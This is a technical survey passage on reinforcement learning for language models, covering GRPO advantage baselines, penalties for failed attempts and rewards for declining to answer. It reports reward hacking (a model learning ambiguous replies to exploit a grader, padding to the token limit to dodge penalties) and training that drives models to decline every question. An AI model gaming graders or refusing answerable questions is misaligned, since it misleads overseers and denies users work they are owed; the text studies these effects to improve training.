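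The softmax rule shows why the expected reward is the dividing line. If option i makes up a share μ_i of the data and p is the data's overall success rate, the logit of i changes on average by

η × [μ_i × (r_i − b) − π_i × (p − b)]

With fresh attempts, b cancels because μ_i = π_i, but with old data it doesn't. If b is between 0 and p, both terms lower the logit of every wrong answer. If b is above p, the second term becomes positive and raises the logit of every option, right or wrong, in proportion to its current probability.

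Suppose p = 0.25, and a wrong answer makes up 10% of the data but now has a probability of 0.6. With b = 0.5, its logit rises by 0.10η because the penalties on the other wrong answers push it up. With b = 0.2, its logit falls by 0.05η.

A group-mean baseline is at this boundary, and Arnal and colleagues' method sets the baseline slightly lower. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) interprets this shift as adding imitation of an older policy to ordinary REINFORCE, the same effect that *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* finds. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports that Arnal and colleagues' method averaged 48.4% on seven mathematics tests, compared with 46.4% for GRPO. It scored higher than GRPO on four tests, including MATH-500 and GSM8K, but lower on AMC23 and both AIME sets.

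This advice to emphasise successes seems to conflict with the 10–20% result above, but the methods differ. The tapered method already weakens penalties on unlikely attempts, while Arnal and colleagues' method relies only on the baseline to limit them.

Advantages that sum to zero don't solve the problem either. *ASymPO* (2026) points out that an attempt's contribution to the loss also depends on its log-probability under the current model. When training runs on slightly old attempts, right and wrong ones can differ in log-probability, so their contributions no longer balance.

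### One success in eight

Failures also outnumber successes on hard questions. In a group of eight answers with one success, the mean reward is 0.125. Without division by the standard deviation, the success has an advantage of +0.875 and each failure has an advantage of −0.125.

Sana, Piovesan and colleagues (2026), in *HPO*, short for Hysteretic Policy Optimization, calculate how common this imbalance is. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected number of negative advantages for each positive one is

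[(1 − p) / p] × [1 − (1 − p)^(G−1)] / [1 − p^(G−1)]

In groups of eight, there are on average 2.6 responses with negative advantages per correct response when the probability p of a correct response is 0.25, 4.7 when p = 0.1, and 6.7 when p = 0.01. The ratio never exceeds 7, because groups with no correct responses have no negative advantages.

The seven penalties add up to −0.875, which exactly balances the single reward. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) derives the general result that, with a group-mean baseline, successes and failures always have the same total weight. Sana and colleagues argue that the many failures can dominate the update, but the greater number of failures can do harm only if something else makes the penalties more effective, such as the overlap between right and wrong attempts.

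HPO multiplies negative advantages by a factor α between 0 and 1. It also drops the division by the standard deviation and scales the loss using the average attempt length instead of each attempt's length. An adaptive version sets α to the number of positive advantages in the batch divided by the number of negative ones, with a minimum of 0.4 in the experiments. If every group had one success in eight attempts, the ratio would be 1/7, so α would be 0.4. The negative advantages in each group would then add up to −0.35, compared with +0.875 for the success.

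Multiplying the penalties by α = 0.4 has the same effect as lowering the baseline from 0.125 to about 0.054 and multiplying the update by 0.925. It also directly protects against displacement, because the correct attempts in the group now lose probability only if α × (s̄₊ · s̄₋) exceeds |s̄₊|². The overlap, s̄₊ · s̄₋, would have to be 2.5 times as large as before to cause this.

The main experiment used TeleLogs, a task in which a model finds the cause of faults in a 5G network. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct solved about 20% of the cases before reinforcement learning.

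| Weight on penalties | Final reward | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 16 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 225 |
| 0.4 | 0.76 | 471 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 653 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 715 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 696 |
| Adaptive | 0.84 | 686 |
| GRPO | 0.73 | 729 |

Without penalties, the model stopped reasoning and gave answers of about 16 tokens. With full penalties, it did no better than GRPO, so the new length scaling cannot explain the improvement at intermediate weights. However, the steep drop between weights of 0.8 and 1 is surprising, and the paper reports only one score for each weight, with no measure of how much scores vary between runs.

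Results on Countdown were mixed. With four numbers, the adaptive version raised a 7B Qwen model's final reward from 0.58 to 0.65. A 3B Llama model learned faster with it, reaching 0.54 after 200 steps compared with GRPO's 0.40, but both methods finished at 0.58. For the 1.5B Qwen model, GRPO was slightly ahead after 200 steps (0.19 to 0.17) and slightly behind at the end (0.20 to 0.23), even though this model had the lowest scores and the adaptive version should help most when success is rare.

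### Conditions for a safe penalty

With fresh attempts and small steps, a penalty does not lower the average log-probability of a group's correct attempts as long as s̄₊ · s̄₋ is no larger than |s̄₊|². Trainers can check for a drop without computing gradients by measuring the log-probability of the correct attempts before and after an update. In the search-agent run, this measurement would have shown a decline from about step 60, while the reward was still rising.

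The condition is easiest to meet when wrong attempts diverge early from correct ones, or when the method does not penalize the steps they share. It also requires at least one correct attempt in the group, so it does not apply to fixed penalties on groups where every attempt failed.

If the attempts come from an older policy, the penalty should shrink as the current model becomes less likely to produce them. If it doesn't shrink, the baseline should be no higher than the expected reward. Even then, a long run on the same data can keep lowering the probability of a wrong answer after the model has stopped producing it, so trainers need to collect fresh attempts or stop early.

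## Ways to learn from questions with no correct attempt

With a group-mean baseline, a group of failed attempts costs as much compute as any other and teaches the model nothing. Trainers can reduce this waste by choosing different questions, by making more attempts, or by giving more weight to the few successes on hard questions. They can also give failures a non-zero advantage whatever the rest of the group did, so that an all-failed group updates the model too. (A later section covers partial credit, which gives some failed attempts a higher reward than others.)

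### Better questions and more attempts

*Dynamic sampling*, part of the 2025 GRPO variant DAPO, discards unanimous groups and keeps sampling until the batch contains only mixed groups, which have both right and wrong attempts. In the run that Nie and colleagues logged, 69% of groups of four were unanimous, so dynamic sampling would have had to generate about 3.3 groups for each one it kept.

The filter also changes the mix of questions in the batch. In groups of eight, a question with a 25% success rate passes the filter 90% of the time, and a question with a 1% success rate passes 7.7% of the time. If the training data contain equal numbers of both, nearly twelve of the easier questions enter the batch for each harder one.

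*Know What You Know* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) compared DAPO with GRPO on several mathematics tests. On MATH-500, DAPO scored 69.8% and GRPO 67.2% with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, while with the 7B version DAPO scored 80.3% and GRPO 80.8%. DAPO also changes the clipping and the treatment of overlong attempts, so these scores do not isolate the effect of dynamic sampling.

Dynamic sampling can identify a useless group only after generating it. *Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) tries to predict this beforehand. For each question in a random pool, a small second model, the Selector, predicts the standard deviation of the rewards that a group of attempts would receive. This is √(p(1 − p)), which is largest when the success rate p is one half. The training program usually picks the question with the highest prediction and occasionally picks a random one. After the main model makes its 16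 attempts, the Selector is trained on the measured standard deviation, so its predictions adjust as the main model improves.

On OpenMathReasoning, a dataset of over three million problems, Qwen2.5-7B reached 52.6% accuracy with the Selector and 48.3% with ordinary GRPO after 17,000 steps. With the Selector, the model matched GRPO's final accuracy in about half as many steps. Both methods used eight GPUs in total, counting the one that ran the Selector. Prompt Curriculum Learning, an earlier method that predicts the success rate instead, reached 50.6% with this model but fell below ordinary GRPO with the other four models in the comparison.

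The Selector saves compute by avoiding questions the model almost never solves, but it does not help the model solve them. When every attempt in a group fails, the Selector's training target is 0, the same as for an impossible question. If a question's success rate is 0.01, the true standard deviation of its rewards is about 0.10, but the measured value in groups of 16 averages only 0.037. The Selector therefore tends to rank such questions too low. It selects them again mainly when training on other questions raises their success rate.

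### More weight for rare successes

*Maximum likelihood reinforcement learning* maximises log p instead of the success rate p itself, as supervised learning would if it could see the correct answers. This gives hard questions far more weight. The logarithm also has a useful expansion:

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

Since pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the gradient of log p is the sum of the gradients of pass@k for all k ≥ 1, each weighted by 1/k.

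A trainer can estimate this gradient with the rejection sampling that Davis and Recht analysed. With a group of G attempts, the expected estimate is the first G terms of the sum. At p = 0.01, a group of eight gives 7.7 times the ordinary gradient in expectation, and a group of 64 gives 47 times. Larger groups therefore change the objective as well as reducing the noise.

Giving hard questions more weight does not always help. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, tried a milder form of this weighting with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, dividing GRPO's advantages by the square root of the group's success rate. This gave the best results on AIME 2025, but a version that favoured easy questions was slightly ahead at pass@1 on MATH and AMC23. The easy-question version also learned fastest at first, but the hard-question version did better later in training.

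Resampling and reweighting both need an occasional success. Dynamic sampling throws an all-failed group away, and reweighting multiplies an advantage of zero.

### A fixed penalty for every failure

Nie and colleagues replace the group mean with a constant. Their *Sign* advantage is

A = 2r − 1

This is the fixed-reference advantage from earlier sections. A correct attempt gets +1 and a wrong one gets −1, so every attempt in a group with no correct answers now gets −1.

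Their main theorem describes the average effect of these penalties. Write q = 1 − p for the probability that an attempt fails. In an all-failed group, each attempt is a random draw from the policy's wrong answers, so a wrong answer y appears with probability π(y)/q. The average gradient of its log-probability is

E[∇ log π(y) | wrong] = Σ_wrong (π(y)/q) × (∇π(y)/π(y)) = ∇q/q

An advantage of −1 reverses the sign. Since q = 1 − p, the average update in an all-failed group is −∇q/q = ∇p/q. All G attempts fail with probability q^G, so over many groups these updates contribute

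q^G × ∇p/q = q^(G−1) × ∇p

The chance of at least one success in the group is pass@G = 1 − q^G, and its gradient is G × q^(G−1) × ∇p. All-failed groups therefore contribute 1/G times the gradient of pass@G. For a small enough step, penalising every attempt in these groups raises pass@G on average, even though none of the attempts was correct.

The theorem is weaker than it may seem. For a single question, pass@G rises whenever p does, so the penalties push in the same average direction as an ordinary success reward. The derivation also assumes p is above zero, and when p is tiny, noise can swamp the average push, as in the earlier three-answer example.

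Sign's average update is 2∇p on every question, which can be smaller than GRPO's on hard questions. At p = 0.01 with groups of eight, GRPO's average update is about 2.6∇p, because GRPO magnifies the rare success. GRPO's update comes entirely from the 7.7% of groups that contain a success, while nearly half of Sign's comes from groups in which every attempt failed.

### How a penalty reaches unsampled answers

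Yu and colleagues explain where the probability goes. They treat each complete answer as one option in a softmax and add up the updates from every attempt in the group. If all the attempts are different, the logit of answer b changes by

Δz_b = η × (A_b − C × π_b)

Here A_b is the advantage of b, or zero if the model did not sample it, and C is the sum of all the advantages in the group. Under GRPO, C is zero, so the logits of unsampled answers do not change. Their probabilities can still change, because every probability in a softmax depends on all the logits, although Yu and colleagues conclude that these probabilities stay constant.

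If C is negative, every unsampled answer's logit rises in proportion to its current probability. In an all-failed group of four under Sign, C = −4. The logit of an unsampled correct answer with a probability of 0.01 rises by 0.04η, and the logit of an unsampled wrong answer with a probability of 0.2 rises by 0.8η. As with single tokens, the penalty mostly promotes alternatives that are already likely.

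Under the formula, the logit of a wrong answer in the group can also rise. If one of the four has a probability of 0.4, its logit changes by (−1 + 4 × 0.4)η = +0.6η. Yu and colleagues suggest that confident mistakes can displace correct answers in this way. However, the formula assumes that all the attempts are different, and a model would often draw such a likely answer more than once. Each extra draw lowers its logit by another η. Averaged over all-failed groups, the logit of a wrong answer falls by η × G × π_b × p/q. For the answer above, with p = 0.01, the average fall is only 0.016η, far less than a typical single update changes the logit in either direction.

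Yu and colleagues tested a net negative advantage by dividing GRPO's advantages for correct attempts by ten. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this gave higher pass@k than GRPO on MATH, AIME 2025 and AMC23, and entropy rose during training. An entropy bonus that raised entropy to about the same level gave worse results than GRPO, so higher entropy alone does not explain the improvement. The method was also unstable. Of two runs with identical settings, one remained fairly steady and the other collapsed after about step 78, while the number of questions with no correct attempt rose.

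A-GRAE reduces the weight on successes only while the average reward in the batch is low, and shifts emphasis from easy to hard questions over time. On MATH, it raised GRPO's pass@1 from 76.5% to 78.3% and its pass@256 from 95.0% to 96.5%. Neither A-GRAE nor the earlier test penalises groups in which every attempt failed, because both rescale GRPO's advantages, which are zero in such groups. The experiments therefore support a net negative advantage only in groups that contain both successes and failures.

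### The GSM8K results

Nie and colleagues tested Sign directly by training Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K for 200 steps. They call their comparison method DrGRPO, but it divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does. The table gives average accuracy on the full test set, with the range over training runs in brackets. The untrained model scored 25.5%.

| Group size | Sign | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 73.8% (64.6–90.1, seven runs) | 28.4% (26.5–30.6, seven runs) |
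| 8 | 85.8% (82.6–93.6, five runs) | 81.7% (80.9–82.2, seven runs) |

With groups of four, GRPO hardly improved on the untrained model. In the logged run, the share of unanimous groups stayed near 70%. In the Sign run with the same random seed, the share of all-failed groups fell from 70% to 10%. With groups of eight, GRPO recovered most of the difference, as expected if a lack of mixed groups was limiting it. However, these runs also accumulated gradients over twice as many batches before each update and had a shorter token limit, so group size was not the only change.

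Nie and colleagues argue that learning from unanimous groups matters more than the size of a method's average update. They support this with another method, TASA, which divides one unit of reward equally among the correct attempts and one unit of penalty equally among the wrong ones. Each attempt in an all-failed group of four gets −0.25. At a success rate of 25%, they calculate an average update of 1.02∇p for TASA and 1.43∇p for GRPO, but TASA still reached 45.9% on GSM8K.

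Sign also improved two stronger models, raising Qwen3-8B from 57.5% to 75.1% and Llama-3.1-8B from 70.4% to 81.7%, although Nie and colleagues did not train either with GRPO for comparison. The weakest model, Qwen3.5-2B, stayed at 17.4%. Nie and colleagues attribute this to its near-zero success rate on most questions, which means the penalties provide almost no signal on average.

The advantage also did not reliably carry over to harder problems. When Nie and colleagues tested the models trained with groups of eight on MATH-500, Sign averaged 29.3% and GRPO 32.3%. Sign's three runs scored 43.4%, 21.4% and 23.2%, while GRPO's all scored between 32.0% and 32.8%. With groups of four, Sign scored 36.8% and GRPO 31.8%, but this compares only one run of each method.

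### Better mathematics or finishing in time

A score of 25.5% on grade-school problems is surprisingly low for this model. That test used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. Nie and colleagues also tested the same untrained model with random sampling on 200 GSM8K questions, with 128 attempts at each and a limit of 512 tokens, and it scored 81.4% at pass@1.

| Model | Greedy test | Sampled test, pass@1 |
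|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 25.5% | 81.4% |
| Trained with GRPO | 28.4% | 85.3% |
| Trained with Sign | 73.8% | 93.2% |

Random sampling would not normally triple a model's accuracy. Sampled attempts also scored badly during training, where the limit was 256 tokens; the average reward in the Sign run started at 0.21. The token limit or the answer format is a more likely explanation. The grader extracts the final number after a marker of four hash signs, so a correct solution scores 0 if it runs out of tokens before the marker or omits it. If both tests used the same grader, the token limit is the more likely of the two causes. Nie and colleagues do not state the limit for the greedy test or report how many attempts ran out of tokens.

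If this explanation is right, Sign mainly taught the model to reach an answer in the required form before the limit. Its gain over the untrained model was 48.3 points in the greedy test but only 11.9 in the sampled one, so about three quarters of the gain may have come from finishing in time or using the right format. Its lead over GRPO also shrank, from 45.4 points to 7.9. The three-quarters estimate is rough because the sampled test used only 200 questions and one trained model per method. GRPO's recovery with groups of eight fits the same explanation, since its greedy score of 81.7% is almost identical to the untrained model's score with 512 tokens.

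Many of the all-failed groups therefore probably came from questions that the model could already solve. In the sampled test, the untrained model had a pass@100 of 97.2%, which rose to 99.0% after training with GRPO and 99.4% after training with Sign. The experiment is good evidence that fixed penalties can quickly remove a common, easily corrected kind of failure, but much weaker evidence about questions beyond the model's mathematical ability. Xiong and colleagues found that penalising all-failed groups did harm when the training set included olympiad-level problems. Regrading the same models with a longer limit and a more flexible answer checker would show how much of the gain comes from better mathematics.

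### Penalties that depend on confidence

Sign penalises a confident mistake and a hesitant guess equally. Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Waste Mistakes*, derive a graded penalty by treating the policy as a judge of its own answers. They take π(y)/D as the estimated probability that answer y is correct, where 1/D is the number of correct answers. Fitting this estimate to right and wrong attempts by maximum likelihood gives each correct attempt a weight of 1 and each wrong one a weight of

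−π(y) / (D − π(y))

If the question has a single correct answer, D = 1. A wrong answer with a probability of 0.1 then gets −0.11, and one with a probability of 0.9 gets −9.

The LENS method needs several adjustments to work with long texts. Because the probability of a complete attempt is extremely small, LENS uses the geometric mean of the attempt's token probabilities. When every attempt in a group fails, it sets D to twice the highest of these means and divides each penalty by the group size. It then subtracts the group's average and multiplies the result by 0.25.

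EGPO, proposed by Zhao and colleagues, measures an attempt's uncertainty by its average negative log-probability per token, as a stand-in for entropy. It divides the group's average uncertainty by the attempt's own to get a weight. For wrong attempts, it keeps this weight between 0.8 and 1, so an uncertain mistake gets a slightly smaller penalty than a confident one. When every attempt in a group fails, each attempt's advantage is −1 times its weight.

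The table applies these rules to four wrong attempts at the same question. The LENS column includes the final factor of 0.25.

| Mean token probability | GRPO | Sign | EGPO | LENS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | −1 | −1.00 | −0.018 |
| 0.7 | 0 | −1 | −1.00 | −0.004 |
| 0.6 | 0 | −1 | −0.87 | +0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −0.80 | +0.016 |
| Sum | 0 | −4 | −3.67 | 0 |

EGPO's penalties are nearly uniform, and their strongly negative sum raises the logits of unsampled answers much as Sign does. LENS makes the less confident mistakes more likely, because subtracting the average turns the smaller penalties into rewards. Its advantages sum to zero, so by Yu and colleagues' formula it does not raise the logits of unsampled answers. It encourages exploration mainly by shifting probability from confident mistakes to less confident ones.

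Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with groups of 16 attempts per question. With GRPO, every attempt failed in almost 45% of groups early in training and about 35% at the end. Averaged over two runs, LENS raised pass@1 on MATH from 54.1% to 56.6% and pass@16 from 72.7% to 75.3%. In a separate comparison with a different training set, pass@1 was 56.9% with GRPO, 58.1% with LENS applied only to all-failed groups, 57.4% with LENS applied only to mixed groups, and 58.6% with LENS applied to both.

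This suggests that all-failed groups provided much of the benefit, but the signal from them is very weak. With 16 attempts per group, the effective advantage of an attempt in an all-failed group is at most 0.015 in either direction, while a lone success in a mixed group gets +3.9. The comparison used only one run per variant, so the differences of about a point could be due to chance.

Zhao and colleagues compared EGPO's graded penalty with a uniform penalty of −1 in all-failed groups, using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The average over three mathematics tests was 62.1% with the uniform penalty and 65.0% with the graded one. (The paper gives the second average as 65.97%, but the three scores in its table average 64.99%.) The paper's main results list lower scores for the same model and method on two of these tests. Using those scores would reduce the graded penalty's lead from 2.9 points to 1.6. Every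 version in this comparison penalised all-failed groups, so the comparison doesn't test whether penalising them is better than skipping them.

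## When there is a third outcome besides right and wrong

Penalising wrong answers leaves the best policy unchanged only if every attempt is either right or wrong. If a model can also reply "I don't know", it can avoid the penalty without finding the right answer. Suppose a right answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −L. The expected reward is then

P(right) − L × P(wrong)

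With three possible outcomes, a policy can be wrong less often without being right more often, and L determines how much that is worth.

### The threshold for answering

If an answer is right with probability p, answering earns p − L × (1 − p) on average and declining earns 0. Answering therefore pays only if

p > L / (1 + L)

Suppose a model has a probability p = 0.2 of answering a question correctly, and declining earns 0. If the penalty L for a wrong answer is 0, answering earns 0.2 on average, so the best policy is to guess. Raising L to 1 reduces that average to 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which makes declining the best policy. The two choices tie at L = 0.25.

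If a right answer scores a, declining scores b and a wrong answer scores c, the model should answer when its probability of being right is above (b − c)/(a − c). If declining scores the same as a wrong answer, this threshold is 0 and the model should always answer. If declining scores the same as a right answer, the threshold is 1 and answering never has an advantage. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a reward of the second kind, which gives 1 to any output that does not contradict retrieved documents and 0 to the rest. Always declining is an optimal policy under this reward, so they relied on a KL penalty and early stopping to preserve the model's other abilities. Qwen3-8B's wrong answers to short questions fell from 60.6% to 27.6%, and its accuracy stayed about the same when it had to guess.

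Besides declining to answer, a model can run out of tokens or end its attempt in a format that the verifier cannot read. If such an attempt scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −1, the model can avoid the penalty by writing until it reaches the token limit.

### Training with different penalties

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) used a method they call Reinforced Hesitation to train a separate model for each of several values of L. They penalised cut-off or malformed outputs by an extra 0.5L, so these scored lower than readable wrong answers. The table gives their results, in per cent, for Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, counting unreadable outputs as wrong.

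| L | Threshold | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5 | 0.1 | 11.4 | 88.6 |
| 1 | 50 | 87.6 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 93.3 |
| 2 | 67 | 85.8 | 8.2 | 6.1 | 93.4 |
| 5 | 83 | 81.8 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 94.0 |
| 10 | 91 | 62.9 | 34.4 | 2.8 | 95.8 |

A penalty of 1 removed almost half of the wrong answers and less than one point of correct ones. Higher penalties removed more correct answers. Raising L from 5 to 10 removed 19 points of correct answers and 2.5 points of wrong ones, so about 88% of the removed answers were right. This is between the thresholds for L = 5 and L = 10, as it should be. Between L = 1 and L = 2, about 90% of the removed answers were right, so the L = 2 model declined slightly too often. These figures are rough because they are net differences between separately trained models.

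Mohamadi and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles in which each character either always tells the truth or always lies. Without a penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never declined to answer. With L = 1, it solved 77.5% and declined 19.5%. The remaining 3% were wrong or unreadable answers. It declined far more often on hard puzzles than on easy ones.

Stating the penalty in the prompt had much less effect. None of eleven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, declined any question on a medical test, even when the prompt stated a penalty of 100. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model on MATH with L varying from prompt to prompt. Its rate of declining changed by only 8 percentage points between L = 0 and L = 10, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models.

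*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO with a score of 1 for right answers, 0 for declining and −1 for wrong answers, and compared this with a two-valued reward that also scored declining as −1. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved web pages in the prompt. The last three rows vary the score for declining.

| Training | Threshold | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
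|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 48.8 | 7.7 | 43.5 |
| Two-valued | 0 | 60.3 | 0.2 | 39.5 |
| Declining scores −0.5 | 25 | 57.7 | 15.4 | 26.9 |
| Declining scores 0 | 50 | 56.6 | 24.0 | 19.4 |
| Declining scores 0.5 | 75 | 50.5 | 33.7 | 15.8 |

When declining earned a reward of 0, the model answered correctly 3.7 percentage points less often than with the two-valued reward, and wrongly 20.1 points less often. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost more correct answers for each wrong answer it avoided. Averaged over four benchmarks with retrieval, its wrong answers fell from 50.1% to 14.6% and its correct answers from 47.9% to 37.6%.

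Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best score for declining. But they judge the models by the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which equals the average reward when declining scores 0. A user who minds wrong answers more could reasonably prefer a score of 0.5.

The grader can also shift the threshold. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model grader with a rule-based one, the model answered 3.6% of questions incorrectly and none correctly, and declined the rest. Rule-based graders often reject correct answers that are worded unexpectedly. If a model is right 80% of the time but the grader accepts only half of its right answers, the measured success rate is 40%, and declining earns more reward on average than answering.

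### How groups without a correct answer favour declining

The threshold depends on the model's chance of being right, which training is supposed to raise. If a model declines a question because it would currently be right only 30% of the time, it also stops producing the correct attempts that could raise that rate to 60%.

Comparison within groups can make this happen early. Suppose seven of eight attempts are wrong and the eighth declines to answer. If wrong answers and declining have the same score, all advantages are zero and the group has no effect. If correct answers score 1, declining scores 0 and wrong answers score −1, the mean reward is −0.875, so the attempt that declines gets an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. GRPO would assign the same advantages if the eighth attempt were correct instead of declining.

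As the model declines more often, fewer groups contain a correct answer. If the model is right 30% of the time when it answers a question, 94% of groups of eight contain a correct answer when it never declines. That share falls to 73% when it declines half the time and to 22% when it declines 90% of the time. Once it always declines, every advantage is zero and learning stops.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also remove the effect of the penalty's size. An attempt that declines in a group with seven wrong ones gets an advantage of +2.65 whether declining scores 0 or −0.9. If nearly every attempt declines, a group that contains an answer usually contains just one, with an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong. Answering then becomes more likely on average only if p is above one half, whatever threshold the trainer intended. Reinforced Hesitation avoids this because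 it uses Dr. GRPO, which omits the division.

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this early shift the "abstention trap". The researchers sampled groups of eight responses from untrained Llama and Qwen models on two sets of factual questions. Among the groups that mixed refusals with other outcomes, the most common kind contained only refusals and wrong answers. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with fixed scores of 1, 0 and −1, the model soon declined more often and its accuracy fell. With a batch size of 64, it ended up declining every question.

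Wei and colleagues used the same scores, but their model did not collapse in this way. Over time, it declined to answer more often in groups without a correct answer and less often in groups with one. The model could use retrieved documents, which may have given it enough correct answers early on to balance the groups without any.

### KARL's remedy

KARL makes each attempt's reward depend on the other attempts in its group. If any attempt is correct, correct attempts score 1 and all others, including those that decline to answer, score −1. If none is correct, attempts that decline score 1 and wrong answers score −1.

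Under this reward, the threshold for answering depends on the group size and on how often the model declines. In a group of eight, an attempt that declines earns 1 only if none of the other seven is correct. If those seven all answer, each with success probability p, declining earns 2(1 − p)⁷ − 1 on average and answering earns 2p − 1. Answering therefore earns more if p > (1 − p)⁷, which holds above about 0.20. In groups of four, the threshold is about 0.32. Consistent with this, Gao and colleagues found that declining was more common with groups of four (56.8%) than with groups of eight (40.6%). The threshold also rises as the model declines more, reaching about 0.63 in groups of eight when nine in ten of the other attempts decline.

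The new reward alone does not remove the trap, because in a group with only wrong answers and refusals, its normalised advantages are the same as under the fixed scores. KARL therefore trains in two stages. During the first half of training, half of the questions use an ordinary success reward, under which such groups have no effect. The other half use the group-dependent reward, so that the model still sometimes declines to answer. In the second half, all questions use the group-dependent reward.

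The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. The last column is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which equals the average reward under fixed scores of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for the third outcome.

| Training | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Correct − wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 | −16.6 |
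| Success reward | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 | +12.6 |
| Fixed 1, 0, −1 | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | +23.4 |
| Group-dependent reward throughout | 36.0 | 50.0 | 14.0 | +22.0 |
| First-stage training throughout | 50.6 | 18.0 | 31.4 | +19.2 |
| Full KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 | +26.0 |

KARL beat the fixed scores even on the reward those scores define, so the model could have learned a better policy than the one it learned from the fixed scores. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the fixed scores did better on that reward. They gave 11.9% correct and 5.1% wrong, a difference of +6.8, while KARL gave 26.3% correct and 24.2% wrong, a difference of +2.1. Only about 43% of KARL's extra answers were right, so declining those questions would have earned more under the fixed scores. Gao and colleagues rate KARL higher for both models because their reliability score gives more credit for answering.

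Using the success reward for every question in the first stage also failed. By the second stage the model had stopped refusing to answer, so no group contained a refusal to reward. 44.5% of its final answers were wrong.

A third outcome can also create a loophole in grading. When a language model graded replies as correct, wrong or declined, the model being trained learned to give ambiguous replies that could count as correct if they contained the answer and as declined if they did not. Gao and colleagues therefore detect refusals by matching phrases before they check correctness.

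### Telling the two effects apart

Declining often may be the best policy under the reward, or training may have pushed the model to decline before it learned to answer. One way to tell is to check whether the model could follow another policy that earns more under the same reward.

In the logic-puzzle experiment, the model trained with a penalty of L = 20 always declined to answer, which earns 0. The model trained with L = 10 earned 0.559 per puzzle when Mohamadi and colleagues scored it with L = 20. Always declining was therefore far from the best policy, and the higher penalty had stopped learning too soon. The L = 10 model also came close to always declining. Around step 80 it declined 97% of the easy puzzles, but by step 300 it declined only 10% of them, while still declining more than 95% of the hard ones.

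In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B with GRPO on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical questions. They scored right answers 1 and wrong answers −1, and varied the score for declining to answer. Each cell below gives the percentages of questions that the model answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined.

| Score for declining | Threshold | Granite | Qwen |
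|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

Neither model declined when declining scored −0.5. That fits the threshold, since a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time. When declining scored 0.3, Granite always declined, which was close to the best available policy. It earned 0.30 per question, while the Granite model trained with a score of 0 for declining would have earned 0.32 under the same reward. That difference is negligible with about 100 test questions.

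Jha and colleagues report that scores from about −0.25 to 0.3 reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy. This holds better for Qwen than for Granite, whose correct answers fell to 15% and then to zero within this range.

Jha and colleagues' results on MATH show how much the starting policy matters. Before training, Granite declined only 0.03% of the questions, so about one in 400 groups of eight responses would contain a refusal. With a reward of −0.25 for declining, it never learned to decline, and reached 66% correct and 34% wrong. They then tried teaching it to decline before reinforcement learning, using supervised training with "I don't know" as the target for questions it had got wrong. After reinforcement learning with the same reward for declining, it declined 81.2% of the questions and answered only 8.6% correctly.

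The average reward was 0.32 for the model that never declined and −0.22 for the one that usually did. The supervised training had therefore led to a much worse policy under the same reward. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may have made recovery harder. When the model that usually declined did answer, it was right 46% of the time, which is above the intended threshold of 37.5% but below the 50% threshold that applies when a model declines on nearly every attempt.

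## Extra reward terms and how normalisation magnifies them

Besides a score for declining, trainers add other terms to a binary success reward to give credit for something short of success. *Partial credit* rewards a partly correct result, such as a program that passes some of its tests. A *format reward* is given for putting the answer where the verifier can find it, and a *progress reward* for reaching an intermediate step, such as the factorisation of 360. With any of these terms, failed attempts at the same question can get different scores, so even a group in which every attempt fails can produce an update. The update favours the failures with higher scores, which are not always closer to success.

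### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

In an experiment from the 1990s, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving towards its goal but did not charge it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, showed how to rule out such loopholes. They give each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and reward only changes in potential:

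F(s, s′) = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

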